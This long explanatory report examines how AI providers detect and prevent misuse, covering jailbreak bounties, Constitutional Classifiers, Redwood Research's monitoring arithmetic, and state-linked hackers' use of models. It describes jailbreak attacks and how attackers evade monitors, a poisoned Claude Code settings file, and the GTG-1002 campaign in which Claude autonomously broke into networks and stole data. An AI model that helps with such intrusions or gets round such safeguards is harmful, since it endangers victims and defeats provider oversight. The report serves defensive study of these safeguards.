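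The same problem occurs outside biology. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request price quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. His briefings to his director described the work as a way to get around European trade controls, but each request to a supplier was mundane. An Iranian user was building malware aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when he broke the work into small pieces that looked like harmless web development.

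But minor misuse often looks ordinary too. The operators of the dating apps ran more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The operators' instructions to Claude read like those of a normal role-play or companionship service, and no single exchange showed the deception or how they made money from it. The provider has to look at the whole operation to catch this misuse, as with the invented bank phisher. Small cases can therefore teach investigators to look past the wording of a request, the skill Sørensen finds missing.

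That skill may still not be enough. Investigating a fraudulent business usually turns up something incriminating, because somebody is being cheated. But a virologist who means harm may have a laboratory, a grant and a plausible medical purpose, just as an innocent one would. Sørensen cites a Danish estimate that up to 30,000 people worldwide hold virology doctorates that qualify them for advanced work with viruses. Suppose 30,000 such virologists use the same model, three of them mean harm, and monitoring flags 90% of dangerous users and 1% of innocent ones. It would flag about 300 innocent virologists and two or three dangerous ones.

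Human investigators could look into 300 people. But to tell them apart, they would need to know who employs them, who pays for the work and what the laboratory orders, and an AI provider may know none of this. Anthropic's answer, after its biological cases, is to offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted access. Sørensen would rather have light checks at every stage between an idea and a weapon, as regulators already do by requiring licences and screening DNA orders. Danish law, for example, requires researchers who develop certain dual-use techniques to ask the authorities whether they need a licence.

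A blind trial would help show how far this argument holds. Trained biologists would pursue a harmful goal on paper while asking a model only ordinary questions. Investigators would try to tell their accounts from those of real laboratories that had agreed to take part, first using the conversations alone, then adding account and institutional records. If the records made a large difference, experience with fraud might transfer after all, because fraud investigators use such records constantly. If the records made no difference, better monitoring by AI providers would not solve the problem.

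### The first catastrophe may come too early to learn from

Defenders can learn from failures only if there are enough of them to study. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that people who assess cyber risk have a "huge sample size" of successful and failed attacks, whereas there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few cases, she finds it hard to say whether a lack of knowledge or something else stops people from using biological weapons. And if the first successful attack kills a million people, whatever defenders learn from it will come too late to save them. Wildavsky made an exception for dangers of this kind, and Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, attach a similar warning to their method for patching jailbreaks quickly.

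The usual answer is that a catastrophe takes many steps, and defenders need to notice only one of them. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a GPT-4-era post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives an example. A would-be bioterrorist needs to put 100 harmful queries to a model. Automated monitors pass the most suspicious 0.1% of all queries to human experts, and each harmful query has a 5% chance of being among them. The chance that all 100 escape review is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the provider catches the plotter about 99.4% of the time.

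This result depends heavily on its assumptions:

- The plotter needs many answers. With ten queries instead of 100, the chance of catching him drops to 40%. Redwood Research doubts that a handful of very good answers would be enough to make a weapon, but acknowledges that its proposal may turn on this.
- Each query is a separate chance to catch him. If he has found a wording that fools every monitor, the hundredth query is as safe for him as the first. Give him a 20% chance of having found one, and the provider catches him only about 80% of the time.
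- Catching him ends the plot. Redwood Research wants identity checks, permanent bans and referral to the FBI. Without these, a banned plotter can start again under another name or with another provider.

The second assumption is the most doubtful. Redwood Research hopes to satisfy it by using varied monitors and banning anyone caught practising jailbreaks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly combine several such layers of safeguards, yet attackers still succeed at a high rate. An update to the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), mentions a study that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks from volunteers, and some evidence that getting round safeguards is taking fewer resources relative to building them. These findings make it risky to assume that every monitor fails independently, but they don't refute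 Redwood Research, because an attack can succeed against the model and still draw attention to the attacker.

Redwood Research also considers the case where many people try. With 200 plotters and a 0.6% chance of missing each one, a provider should expect to miss about one. Redwood therefore proposes that if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with a model, the provider should either shut off access to the model's biological capabilities or make its monitoring much more reliable. Under this rule, foiled plots would serve as the survivable failures that are missing according to the argument. But these plots would be attempts at catastrophe, so even if the rule worked perfectly, it would not show that anyone learns much from scams.

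The history of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, supports the idea that building weapons takes many difficult steps. Sørensen cites a reconstruction that counts at least six failed biological attacks by the cult between 1990 and 1995. The cult grew the wrong strains, could not dry its spores, and repeatedly interrupted its work because it feared a police raid. But it learned from these failures, switched to chemical weapons, and in 1995 killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway. The failed attacks had not led the authorities to stop the cult in time.

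The dispute depends largely on how many exchanges with a model a plotter needs and how often someone who gets past one monitor gets past all of them. Researchers could measure both. Hacking is easier to defend against on both counts. Redwood Research points out that AI mostly makes hacking cheaper, so a provider might keep the damage below $100 million while letting through tens of thousands of harmful requests. In biology, a few hundred such requests could be too many.

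### Success against small attackers breeds false confidence

The last argument follows from the worry about visibility, though nobody seems to have made it explicitly about AI misuse. If skilled attackers move to downloaded models, a provider's records will show fewer serious cases, just as they would if its safeguards had improved. Managers who see the numbers fall may then spend less on looking for the attackers who left.

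The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence that defences are good. Suppose that good defences leave a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year and poor ones a 2% chance. Five years without a catastrophe are then 99.5% likely with good defences and 90% likely with poor ones. Someone who initially thought good and poor defences equally likely should, after those five years, be only about 52% confident that the defences are good. The argument assumes that people become much more confident than this, an assumption that experiments on near misses can help to test.

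AI companies don't sound complacent in public. Transformer notes that they now emphasize uncertainty about biological risks more than they did a year earlier, and Anthropic's account of the misuse it stopped includes unflattering details, such as a banned operator who returned within days. Small incidents may even have made Anthropic less confident, since each one exposed something its safeguards had missed. But public statements are only a rough guide to how a company spends its money.

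Defenders can also make the opposite mistake. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that people who fixate on hypothetical AI-powered attacks through unknown software flaws "risk preparing for the wrong fight". It cites a count by the security company CrowdStrike in which attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89% from 2024 to 2025, mostly with existing methods. A hospital that neglected ordinary phishing to prepare for an exotic attack would be making a mistake. This objection is strong in hacking, where ordinary attacks are numerous and costly, but much weaker in biology, where there are no everyday attacks to neglect.

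The best evidence on overconfidence would be what providers do after their incident counts fall. If they then cut investigators or drop tests they might fail, small successes are making them less safe. If they keep paying for such tests regardless of the counts, overconfidence is no reason to worry about learning from small incidents.

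## The case for building defences before any incident, through red teaming and synthetic attacks

A company that keeps attacking its own safeguards, even when it sees few incidents, is already doing what the anticipation view recommends. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the main reason for not waiting, which is that rare catastrophes offer few early warnings and little chance to respond step by step. The company therefore takes "a preventive approach" to new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, as Wildavsky's exception would allow.

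The anticipation view also challenges the learning view. If a provider can learn everything from simulated attacks that it would from real ones, a scam still hurts its victims but has no defensive benefit, and a company can't justify releasing a weakly guarded model by what it will learn from the abuse. OpenAI's policy of releasing models gradually and studying their misuse assumes that providers can learn things from real use that they can't learn from tests, though hardly anyone proposes tolerating scams for the sake of the lessons. Biology is a good place to check that assumption, because providers have had to build safeguards there with very few real attacks to learn from.

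### Training a classifier without real cases

The best-documented example is a family of classifiers that Anthropic built to keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic made the first ones.

They start with a written list of rules, which they call a constitution. It describes what the classifier should block, such as advice on purifying restricted chemicals or producing them in bulk, and what it should allow, such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Including permitted topics keeps the classifier from treating all chemistry as suspicious.

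The researchers then have a language model without refusal training write questions in every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. They filter out any refusals it still produces. To add variety, they translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also give a model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and have it generate new attacks.

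The researchers train two classifiers on this material, one for users' requests and one for the model's answers. Because users expect to see an answer as the model writes it, the second classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. In training, each answer has a label y, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. At every position T′, the researchers penalise the classifier for the gap between y and its estimate p(y = 1 | t₁, …, t_T′), which uses only the tokens up to that position. In use, the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more harmful answers, but also more harmless ones.

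None of these steps requires a real case of somebody trying to make a weapon. Even the harmless examples came from contractors, not Claude's users. But researchers discovered some of the known jailbreaks, and ordinary users of earlier chatbots came up with others. Anthropic also needed real conversations to measure how often the classifiers interrupted harmless users. So Anthropic built these defences without a catastrophic incident, but it drew on years of public experience with jailbreaks, and some of that experience probably came from minor misuse.

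### What the tests found

Anthropic first tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly every question in a field. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours searching, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid them $95,000.

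None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even counting answers with only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. If only answers with full detail are counted, the most successful tester got six across all his reports. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it much easier to defend than a system that a company could sell.

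The researchers then trained a cheaper version on rules about chemical weapons and attacked it with generated jailbreaks. It blocked over 95% of them, while Claude with only its refusal training blocked 14%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, which was not a statistically significant difference in a sample of 5,000. It raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get a version of Claude guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but then four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000. In the earlier automated tests, no single technique had answered every question, so human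 attackers may have found something that the generated attacks missed. However, the demo made their work easier, because an automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems that guard against questions about weapons. It counts a flaw as high-risk if a single attack gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

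| System | High-risk flaws found | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
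| A probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe in the last system applies a simple formula to numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and found no universal jailbreak.

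The cost clearly fell, but the evidence that protection improved is weaker. If the newest system were no better than the oldest, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation assumes that all attempts were equally skilled, which they were not. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the bounty for the third system, but expert testers outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Whether a test finds flaws therefore depends a good deal on who does the testing.

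The software developer Simon Willison objected to the original contest's focus on universal jailbreaks, because an attack that gets answers to only some of the questions also exposes a gap. How much that gap matters depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues describe a multi-step project in which an attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time, the rate of their most successful tester. If he needed detailed answers for ten independent steps, he would get all of them only about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10 ≈ 0.006). If he could already do eight of the steps himself, he would get the other two answers 36% of the time. The same classifier could therefore seriously hinder a novice but only slightly hinder a virologist who needs help with two steps.

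### Paying people to break in

Since May 2025, Anthropic has run a standing bounty that pays up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak and smaller amounts for partial ones. It has averaged more than 100 active participants a month. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement and get free accounts, which they use to try to get answers to eight biological questions. Anthropic monitors these attempts and trains on them, so the bounty supplies new attacks as well as a measure of how strong the defences are. Anthropic usually runs a separate bounty before a major change to its classifiers.

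By February 2026, bounty participants and other outside testers had found several jailbreaks. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though this took longer than it had hoped. In its limited tests, most of these jailbreaks also made the model's answers worse, sometimes much worse.

OpenAI first ran separate contests for individual products. Its *Bio Bug Bounty* offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks, to answer ten biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team that managed it with several prompts. The *GPT‑5 Bio Bug Bounty* set the same challenge for a newer model, and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) narrowed it to five biological questions in a single product. That July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announced a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.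 OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether anyone had won, so the higher reward shows that it values these jailbreaks more, but not whether they have become harder to find.

A bounty works only if people who find a flaw would rather report it than sell or use it. Anthropic watches black markets for signs that jailbreaks sell for more than it pays. This makes sense when the finder is a criminal who trades in jailbreaks, but someone who wants to kill many people will not report their method for a $45,000 bounty.

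Both companies also rely on specialists. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, tested two models released six months apart. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that, for certain kinds of harmful request, the later model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. The time needed rose from "minutes to several hours", according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

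Its measurements support the anticipation view, because they suggest that the progress came from companies' own efforts. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team credits targeted investment, for example in separate classifiers, rather than the growing ability of the models. His team needed about five hours to get past one model's defences on a narrow set of biological requests, and he stresses that robustness varies widely between subjects. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's view that the differences between systems usually reflect "how much company effort and resource" went into the defences. If so, companies made real progress against biological misuse by deciding to spend money on it, without a steady flow of biological incidents to force them.

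Several hours of expert work is still a low barrier for a state or a determined group. NewsTimes' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation could make expert hours a poor measure of safety, since an attacker who obtains the tool doesn't need the expertise.

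Defenders can automate their work too. OpenAI used intensive automated red teaming to find universal jailbreaks and improve the safeguards on its GPT-5.6 models. It then used new training techniques on their successor, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that old weaknesses have not returned. These are the company's own tests, and a defence can improve faster against familiar attacks than against attackers in general.

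Preparing for the worst cases may also help with more ordinary ones. The UK institute has tested OpenAI's biological safeguards continuously since May 2025, and OpenAI says it used lessons from its biological work when it designed protections for AI agents. The learning view relies on lessons transferring in the opposite direction, from minor misuse to catastrophic misuse. A company that prepared for a catastrophe first could get some protection against everyday misuse, though OpenAI does not say how much.

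### A design for biology that assumes jailbreaks will work

Redwood Research proposed a safeguard that doesn't depend on a model reliably resisting jailbreaks. The provider would remove biological data, especially on virology and synthetic biology, from its main model's training data, then check that the model is weak at biology. Most customers would lose little, and for those who need biology, the provider would train a second version on the missing data and serve it separately. Customers of that version would have to prove their identity, perhaps with a passport, and pay perhaps five times the usual price, which would discourage casual use and help pay for monitoring.

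Several monitors then check for bioterrorism and jailbreak attempts. One might read only questions and another only answers, and the provider can reword or leave out parts of what each monitor receives, so that an input that gets past one is less likely to get past them all. Biologists review the most suspicious exchanges, and might also check a few at random from every customer. The provider can suspend an account pending review, or pass moderately suspicious questions to a weaker model. It decides on bans and referrals to the FBI based on the biologists' review.

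Redwood's design needs almost nothing from past incidents. Red teams of biologists and language model experts would test it by trying to ask perhaps 50 varied questions about bioterrorism, and it would pass only if they would very probably get caught before they finished. The test therefore measures how hard it is to get many answers before somebody notices. Participants in a bounty can fail thousands of times without losing their accounts, so a bounty measures only how hard it is to get an answer at all.

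The plan still depends on how many questions an attacker needs. Redwood assumes at least hundreds and possibly thousands, while Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens, spread over weeks or months. With the odds in Redwood's worked example, the provider would have only an 84% chance of catching someone who asks 36 questions. Anthropic also admits that an attacker might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. Monitoring for repeated questions would then do little, and the provider would have to block the first questions.

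Anthropic has adopted parts of this approach. It removed some training data to reduce dangerous abilities, and it exempts vetted customers from the classifiers, including a large life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions. But Anthropic has put less emphasis on reviewing conversations after the fact, which it did not find "actionable enough to prioritize". Redwood's design depends on that kind of review, so the success of Anthropic's classifiers is not evidence that the design works.

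### What simulated attackers lack

Testers and criminals attack a model for different reasons. In the first Anthropic bounty, the most successful reports mostly exploited the automatic grader instead of defeating the safeguards. They earned points with answers that were often much less useful than an unguarded model's. Someone who wants a weapon gains nothing from a high score. Testers could also earn the reward with answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to push further. But a tester who fails loses only time, while a criminal may lose his account or attract the police. Bounties could therefore make safeguards look either stronger or weaker than they are.

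The tests also leave out most of what surrounds a real attack. Anthropic gives its bounty participants accounts, so they never have to buy access from a reseller or steal a key from a customer with an exemption, and they don't have to order materials or find a laboratory. Testers can reproduce more of a real attack in hacking than in biology, because nobody can safely rehearse a biological attack to the end. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK institute has measured models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours.

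Participants in Anthropic's biology trials write plans but don't carry them out. In one trial, they had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those using only the internet, but every plan contained critical errors. Anthropic says it is hard to tell from such scores how great the real danger is, because it doesn't know how skilled attackers would be or how much depends on practical laboratory experience. A real case would give information on both, but could cause the harm that defences are meant to prevent.

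A classifier trained on generated examples learns only the dangers its developers thought to put in the rules, so it may miss attackers nobody has imagined. Early users of GPT-3 misused the model in ways OpenAI's staff had not expected, which suggests that this is a serious weakness. Anthropic's argument for its safeguards assumes that attackers want roughly what its rules cover, although the rules are broad. But testers can also find problems a company did not expect. In one contest, a report that looked like a universal jailbreak led Anthropic to a mistake in how it had installed the classifier, which let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Anthropic learned of the flaw before anyone had used it to do harm.

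Testers also differ from the people they stand in for. Anthropic chose its first group for their available time, red-teaming experience and "demonstrated ethical judgment", and the last criterion excludes the people they were meant to imitate. More importantly, people who are good at jailbreaks are not usually virologists. Sørensen's hypothetical scientist asks ordinary technical questions and needs no jailbreak, so a contest built around eight forbidden questions doesn't test whether anybody would notice him. Anthropic considers his approach unlikely to succeed because it designed its classifiers with such tactics in mind. It could check by hiring virologists and letting them choose their own questions, so this is more a fault in the present contests than a limit of simulation, but companies have no similar remedy for dangers they have failed to imagine.

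### Comparing simulated attacks with real ones

Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of red-team attacks with attacks that providers see in use. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, whose testers found universal jailbreaks against its biological safeguards between May 2025 and February 2026. The company knew of no public ones in that period, and the contractors who search private forums for it found none either. Its testers may be ahead of real attackers, or attackers may be keeping working jailbreaks secret, as they have good reason to do. Anthropic acknowledges that its contractors may not have reached the places where people share them. It is somewhat reassured that many of the jailbreaks its testers found exploit overlapping weaknesses, so blocking a known jailbreak may also block undiscovered ones.

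Providers do seem to think real traffic adds something. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to what real users send could improve their classifiers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes tests that combine difficult requests from real users with attacks by human red teams. Astra did better than its predecessor on these tests, but a combined result does not show whether performance against the red team predicts performance against real users.

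A provider could test whether real fraud cases improve a classifier trained on generated examples. It could train one classifier on generated examples alone and another on the same examples plus last year's real cases, set both to the same rate of false refusals, and see which catches more fraud over the next six months. If they did equally well, the real cases would have added nothing. The comparison would still miss any fraud that nobody detected, and biology has too few real cases to run it. Anthropic's review of past conversations was one possible source of real cases. In 2025 the company said this work might identify jailbreaks in actual use and measure how often people discovered them, but it later decided to put its effort elsewhere.

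## How often skilled and state-sponsored users are detected

Nobody knows what share of skilled attackers AI companies catch, because nobody knows how many they miss. The learning view depends on that share being reasonably high, because a company learns only from misuse it notices. If most skilled users go unnoticed, it will learn mainly from careless ones. The best public evidence comes from company disclosures about users linked to governments and from a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking.

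### Disclosures since February 2024

OpenAI and Microsoft made the first major disclosure in February 2024. They named five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, which had mostly used OpenAI's models for research, translation and help with code. OpenAI closed their accounts.

Google Threat Intelligence Group now reports every few months. It can see more than most AI companies because Google also owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates computer break-ins for victims. The May 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on Mandiant's cases, the use of Google's Gemini models, and the group's own research. The November edition drew on similar sources, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* (2026).

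Over these editions, the state-linked groups seem to have asked AI models for more and more help. In the February 2026 edition, a Chinese group used Gemini to compile information on people in Pakistan, and an Iranian group used it to write phishing emails based on its targets' biographies, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. Two other China-linked groups used models to audit code and analyse its weaknesses, according to iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025*. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* reports that by May, Chinese and North Korean groups were showing strong interest in finding and exploiting software flaws.

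In September, Google reported that a Chinese espionage group had tried to use Gemini to design a system that would observe a target, decide what to do next and do it. Google disabled the group's assets while the group was still trying to build the system, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Another Chinese group switched between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex to write attack code and fix errors. A third, which Google calls BASIN CASTLE, asked models for help when something went wrong during an intrusion, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026).

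Account monitoring would probably miss one case in the November edition. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes how suspected North Korean hackers attacked cryptocurrency platforms by changing a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When a victim started the tool, it downloaded a back door. The victim was an ordinary customer, so there was no attacker's account to ban. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) mentions Chinese and Iranian groups from the same edition.

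The table lists the main disclosures discussed here, including two from OpenAI that came up earlier.

| Disclosed | Company | Countries | Uses | How investigators found it, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI and Microsoft | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | Research, translation, help with code | Joint work by the two companies |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | China | Break-ins run largely by an AI agent | Suspicious use of Claude |
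| February 2026 | Google, via ITPro and iAfrica | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | Profiles of targets, phishing, code analysis | Use of Gemini |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI | China | Propaganda against Japan's prime minister | Status reports that the user asked ChatGPT to polish |
| May 2026 | Google, via Scoop | China, North Korea, Russia | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Mandiant's cases, Gemini, Google's own research |
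| September 2026 | Google, via Help Net Security and Financial Express | China | Automated attack tools, help during intrusions | Mandiant's cases, Gemini, criminal forums |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Russia, China, Iran, United Arab Emirates, Mali | Espionage, propaganda, surveillance, weapons software | Mostly its own investigations, with one outside tip |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Russia, Iran | Propaganda | – |
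| November 2026 | Google, via Khaama Press and Hindustan Times | China, Iran, North Korea | Research on targets, theft from cryptocurrency platforms | Mandiant's cases, tracking of known groups, Google's platform defences |

Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these cases, because they are selected and the companies don't know how many state-linked operations used their models. Anthropic describes its September 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it had found, and warns that they are not typical misuse. The table would look much the same whether the companies had caught most state-linked operations or very few.

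A company that hires more investigators will find more cases, so a longer list doesn't mean that more spies are using AI. It will also find them where it looks, and Western investigators watch China, Iran, North Korea and Russia most closely. People in some of these countries can reach American models only by disguising their location, which itself looks suspicious. A government whose staff can buy a subscription would stand out less. Anthropic reported a rare case from outside these four countries, in which an operator working for officials in the United Arab Emirates ran some 300 fake influencer accounts.

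An absence of cases is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and points out that they have stronger safeguards. The safeguards may have kept attackers away, or the only attackers on those models may have been skilled enough to go unnoticed.

### Mistakes that gave attackers away

In its September report, Anthropic states how it found each of the nine propaganda cases. It credits its own detection or investigations for seven, and the other two began with outside tips. A group of researchers who track the Russian mercenary company Wagner alerted it to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI warned it about a Kenyan campaign after seeing a banned user return. These tips show that Anthropic's own monitoring misses some operations, though nine selected cases are too few to estimate how many. Anthropic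 also found all six weapons cases itself, but it is much less specific about how it first noticed the hackers.

Many of the state-linked users revealed a lot about themselves. Three Iranian propaganda operators used foreign phone numbers and disguised their location, but repeatedly told Claude where they were and what their employer and job were. One user in a Chinese operation against religious groups said he was an information security officer for the state. A state employee who uses a chatbot for office work may have no training in covert operations, so catching him shows little about how well a company would detect a professional spy.

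Technically skilled attackers can also be indiscreet. Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking team, probably in Changsha, that had targeted about fifty organisations and used AI agents to look for unknown flaws in security products. One of the team's workflows produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Two members were undergraduates, and Anthropic learned which security company one of them was interviewing with. This is good evidence that providers can catch some technically strong attackers, but weaker evidence that they can catch equally skilled attackers who reveal less about themselves.

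Google's recent finds also depended on mistakes. Help Net Security reports that an operator left a server exposed, which let Google find a system for collecting stolen credentials that held more than 23,800 passwords and keys. Google said in September that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. In November it reported the first one, called exploit_agent, which compares the code of popular web applications before and after each security fix to work out what the fix repaired, then attacks sites that have not installed it. NTN24 reports that Google found this system on an exposed server as well. Someone running a similar system on a properly secured server could have avoided detection.

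For now, automated attacks are fairly conspicuous. According to NTN24, current tools favour speed over stealth and leave recognisable traces. Google expects this to change as models improve.

Even successful detection can come too late. A weapons team in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude to write and review guidance software, and had test-fired a rocket before Anthropic banned it. The test seems to have failed, but the team had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. A consultant working for Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local models, so banning his account did not affect it. By contrast, Anthropic caught a commercial surveillance firm at the pilot stage, apparently before it had used its system against anyone. A list of detected operations would count all three as successes,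 so a useful record would also include how far each operation had got.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

The largest collection of cases is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by three Anthropic employees. It covers accounts the company banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some of these accounts, and investigators found others. The study includes only accounts with enough detail to compare against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, which are aims such as stealing data, and hundreds of techniques for achieving them.

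Users whom Anthropic stopped at the first request, or who spread small requests over many accounts, might not have left enough detail to be included in the study. The study therefore probably underrepresents careful attackers compared with all the hackers Anthropic banned, and even more so compared with all the hackers who used Claude.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

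- Up to 35 points for the threat, which covers how clear the user's intent is, how skilled he seems, what other intelligence suggests, and how he tries to avoid detection.
- Up to 35 points for how much the model could help with the harm, with more points for tools that can act automatically.
- Up to 30 points for actual or potential impact, based on scores from Anthropic's classifiers and on investigators' judgement.

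Guru and colleagues add the parts of their risk score. Many risk formulas multiply them, which makes the total zero whenever one part is zero, but Guru and colleagues want to notice a user who has built working malware even if they know of no victim. The score therefore measures how much a case should worry defenders, and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of banned accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Suppose 300 low-risk and 300 higher-risk users were active in each half of the year, and Anthropic caught 60% of the low-risk users in both halves. If it caught 30% of the higher-risk users in the first half and 76% in the second, their share of banned accounts would rise from 33% to 56% with no change in who was using Claude.

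For detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to get about two and a half times better at catching higher-risk users, relative to low-risk ones, within months. That would be a large improvement, and the accounts' behaviour also changed. Looking for valid accounts inside a network the attacker had already entered became 8.9% more common, while phishing became 8.6% less common. Some of the rise is probably real. But the impact score depends partly on the classifiers, so improving them could both catch more dangerous users and raise the scores of those they catch. The study doesn't separate these effects.

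Its other main result is that technical skill is a weak predictor of risk. After removing skill from the score, Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score, which means that differences in skill account for roughly 8% (0.28 squared) of the remaining variation. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

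If accurate, this supports the learning view in hacking. If unskilled people can now carry out dangerous operations, a provider that catches mostly unskilled people will still see dangerous operations and can learn from them. But the correlation covers only users whom Anthropic caught. If Anthropic tends to miss people who are both skilled and dangerous, skill and risk will look less closely related among banned accounts than they are among all attackers. Claude also graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, which may underrate experts who let the model do the work.

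The task a user wanted done was a better sign of risk. The strongest single marker was lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a network. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for it, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Most of the others wanted help preparing for an attack, and 560 of them asked for malware.

### GTG-1002

The highest-scoring attacker in the study, with the maximum of 100, is the Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Anthropic disclosed its espionage campaign in November 2025.

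Its operators ran Claude Code on a computer set up for security testing and connected it to freely available hacking tools. They chose the overall direction, and the model carried out most of the steps. Guru and colleagues describe how one intrusion went:

1. Claude scanned the victim's internet-facing services, dozens of them, and mapped what it found.
2. It exploited a flaw in a public web server that let it pass commands through to the victim's internal cloud systems.
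3. Inside, it found administrators' portals, databases and logging servers, and decided what to probe next without waiting for an operator.
4. It collected keys and access tokens, and used them to move through the rest of the cloud environment.
5. It gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records and documents about how the systems worked.
6. A human directed the final download to the attackers' own machine.

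This group used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 ATT&CK tactics. That is nearly twice the median of 16 techniques, but counting techniques would not have singled the group out, because dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar totals and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group was unusual because the model linked the stages together and made tactical decisions by itself, which ATT&CK has no category for.

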